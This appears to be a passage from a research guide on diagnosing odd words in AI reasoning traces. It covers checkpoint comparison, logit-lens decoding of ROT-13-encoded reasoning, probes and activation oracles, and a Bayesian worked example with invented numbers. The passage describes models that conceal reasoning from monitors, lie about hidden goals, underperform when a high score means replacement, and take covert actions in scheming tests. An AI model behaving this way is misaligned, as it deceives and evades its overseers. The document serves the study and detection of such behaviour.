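### Following a quirk through checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training can show when a quirk began. A habit inherited through distillation should be present before reinforcement learning starts. Leftover tokens should spread during reinforcement learning. A word whose meaning is drifting should spread too, and what it refers to should change. A serving artefact should show no trend across checkpoints if the researcher runs them all in the same way.

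Comparing checkpoints can overturn a confident explanation, as it did when o3's long loops turned out to be much rarer before its safety training. But many things change between two checkpoints. Saving more of them narrows down when a quirk appeared. To identify the cause, a developer has to repeat that part of training without the suspected factor.

### Reading internal activations

The logit lens is a method that converts the numbers from an intermediate layer of a model into words, as if that layer were the last. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". They could translate the coded reasoning with the logit lens, most accurately in the middle and later layers. By adding automated paraphrasing,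 they reconstructed whole transcripts with substantial accuracy.

If "vantage" stood for some ordinary word in o3's reasoning, this method might reveal it. ROT-13 is an easy case, though, because every coded word has exactly one English equivalent. A word whose meaning has drifted may have no English equivalent, and a leftover token has no meaning to decode.

Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a particular idea in a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. The probe may also be detecting something trivial, such as the word "test" in the prompt rather than reasoning about graders. To check for this, *Why2Speak* (2026) describes training a second classifier on the text alone and seeing how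 much the activations add. The researchers also chose which layer to read without looking at the data used for the final score, since picking the best layer afterwards would exaggerate the result.

A newer tool, the activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers used one on models with a hidden goal. They removed the written reasoning, asked the model whether it had been truthful and filled in the answer "Yes". The oracle saw the activations but none of the text. Given a lie about the hidden goal and an honest answer, it would rank the lie as more suspicious 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

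*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, mainly because they leave out what they have detected. If an oracle finds no deception behind "disclaim disclaim vantage", that would therefore be only modest evidence that there is none.

Even a correct reading does not show whether the idea affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this point about the logit lens and combines the lens with a test of whether an effect on the answer passes through the trace.

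### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the result to expect from five of the tests if nothing else interferes. The other tests separate the explanations less cleanly.

| Explanation | Sound host | Delete only the odd words | Rewrite in plain English | Reverse the incentive | Follow through checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving artefact | Quirk disappears | No loss, perhaps a gain | No loss, perhaps a gain | No change | No trend |
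| Shorthand | Quirk stays | Accuracy falls | No loss, but more tokens | No change | Grows while training rewards brevity |
| Semantic drift | Quirk stays | Accuracy may fall | No loss if the rewriter knows the new meaning | Changes if the word concerns the incentive | Meaning shifts gradually |
| Leftover tokens | Quirk stays | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | No change | Becomes more common without gaining a meaning |
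| Distillation | Quirk stays | Depends on the original cause | Depends on the original cause | Depends on the original cause | Present from the start |
| Training fault | Quirk stays | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | Changes if the fault involves graders | Begins or grows at one stage |
| Deliberate concealment | Quirk stays | Hidden task suffers | Hidden task suffers | Changes | Grows after training penalises open statements |

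Accuracy on the visible task may be the wrong measure for detecting concealment. A model that used odd words to plan something else could still answer the question correctly with those words removed.

### One odd trace through three tests

Suppose a reader picks a trace at random. In it, an open model is tidying a spreadsheet and writes "porters tally, porters tally, keep col B clean", though the task doesn't involve porters. The reader gives a 40% chance to a serving artefact, 40% to a leftover token, 19% to "porters" having become a word for graders, and 1% to deliberate concealment. All the figures in this example are invented.

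The reader first runs the same prompts on a second host and finds "porters" just as common there. This result has a 5% chance if the word is a serving artefact, since both hosts might share a fault, and a 90% chance under each of the other three explanations. To apply Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the probability of each of the four explanations by the chance of the result under that explanation, then rescales the four products to add up to 100%.

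Next, the reader deletes "porters" from many traces and the same number of ordinary filler words from others. Accuracy is the same in both groups. This result has a 90% chance if the word is an artefact or a leftover. It has a 50% chance under the other two explanations, because thoughts about a grader may not affect whether the spreadsheet is right.

Finally, the reader adds to the prompt that a high score will lead to the model's replacement, and in a second version that a low score will. "Porters" becomes more frequent only in the first version, where the model has a reason to underperform. This result has a 5% chance if the word is an artefact or a leftover, 40% if it is a word about graders, and 60% if it is used for concealment.

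| Explanation | Start | After the second host | After deleting the word | After reversing the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving artefact | 40% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Leftover token | 40% | 64% | 75% | 30% |
| Word for graders | 19% | 31% | 20% | 63% |
| Deliberate concealment | 1% | 2% | 1% | 5% |

The odds that "porters" means graders rather than being a leftover token start at about 1 to 2. The second-host test leaves them unchanged, the deletion test lowers them to about 1 to 4, and the incentive test raises them to about 2 to 1. A reader who stopped after two tests would have been fairly confident that "porters" was a leftover token. Concealment is still unlikely after all three tests, because its probability started at 1% and the incentive test barely separates it from ordinary reasoning about graders.

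Likelihood ratios can be multiplied like this only if each one takes the earlier results into account. Suppose the reader has an AI judge look for grader-related reasoning in the same samples from the incentive test, and the judge finds more of it in the first version. Treating this as new evidence, with another likelihood ratio of 8, would raise the odds from 2 to 1 to about 17 to 1. But the judge is reading the same samples and probably reacting to the same word, so the true ratio may be close to 1.

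Different tests can also share a weakness. Deleting words and rewriting a trace both give the model unfamiliar text, so if accuracy falls after the first, it will probably fall after the second, whether or not the odd words mean anything. Suppose a fall after deletion is twice as likely if the words matter as if they don't. Given that result, a fall after rewriting might be only 1.2 times as likely, which gives a combined ratio of 2.4 instead of the 4 expected from two independent tests with a ratio of 2 each.

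### What text alone cannot show

A test that only reads a trace cannot establish what a model intended. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, at the start of alignment training, reasoned at length about what somebody wanted it to think they wanted. Such reasoning can support nearly any interpretation.

A trace can also omit something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 traces where it followed the hint without mentioning it. No single sentence revealed the hint. The bias built up gradually, partly because the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. The researchers could find this only by comparing many runs with and without the hint.

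To be evidence of intent, a quirk must both respond to incentives or oversight and correlate with the model's behaviour. If "watchers" became more common whenever o3 had an incentive to hide something, but o3 then behaved honestly, it might only have been considering an option it rejected. If o3 misbehaved equally often with and without the word, we could learn little about the misbehaviour from the word.

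The evidence that reasoning affects behaviour is stronger if changing the reasoning changes the action. In the tests for scheming, researchers removed remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" from models' traces, or inserted them, and the rate of covert actions changed. Nobody has published the same experiment for "watchers" or "vantage". Even a clear result would show only that the model was responding to a particular situation. Showing that it had a lasting goal would require evidence from many different tasks.

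### What to report with an odd trace

Much of the argument over R1 could have ended sooner with better records. Jose's settings named two hosts, and nostalgebraist learned that only one of them had handled the requests because the saved files recorded it. Another of Jose's runs had not recorded the host at all. Anyone who publishes an odd trace should include:

- the host, the date and the numerical precision that the host states
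- the temperature, top-p and limit on length
- the exact model version or checkpoint, and anything known about training that affected its traces
- the prompt and the full trace, since a summary may leave out or reword the odd part
- how the trace came to light, how many others the person read, and several random samples from the same runs
- how often the quirk appears on ordinary tasks of similar length and difficulty, with the grading instructions if a model did the counting
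- what the model did afterwards, including in runs without the quirk

An outsider can supply nearly all of this for an open model, but usually only the developer can supply the full traces and earlier checkpoints of a closed one.
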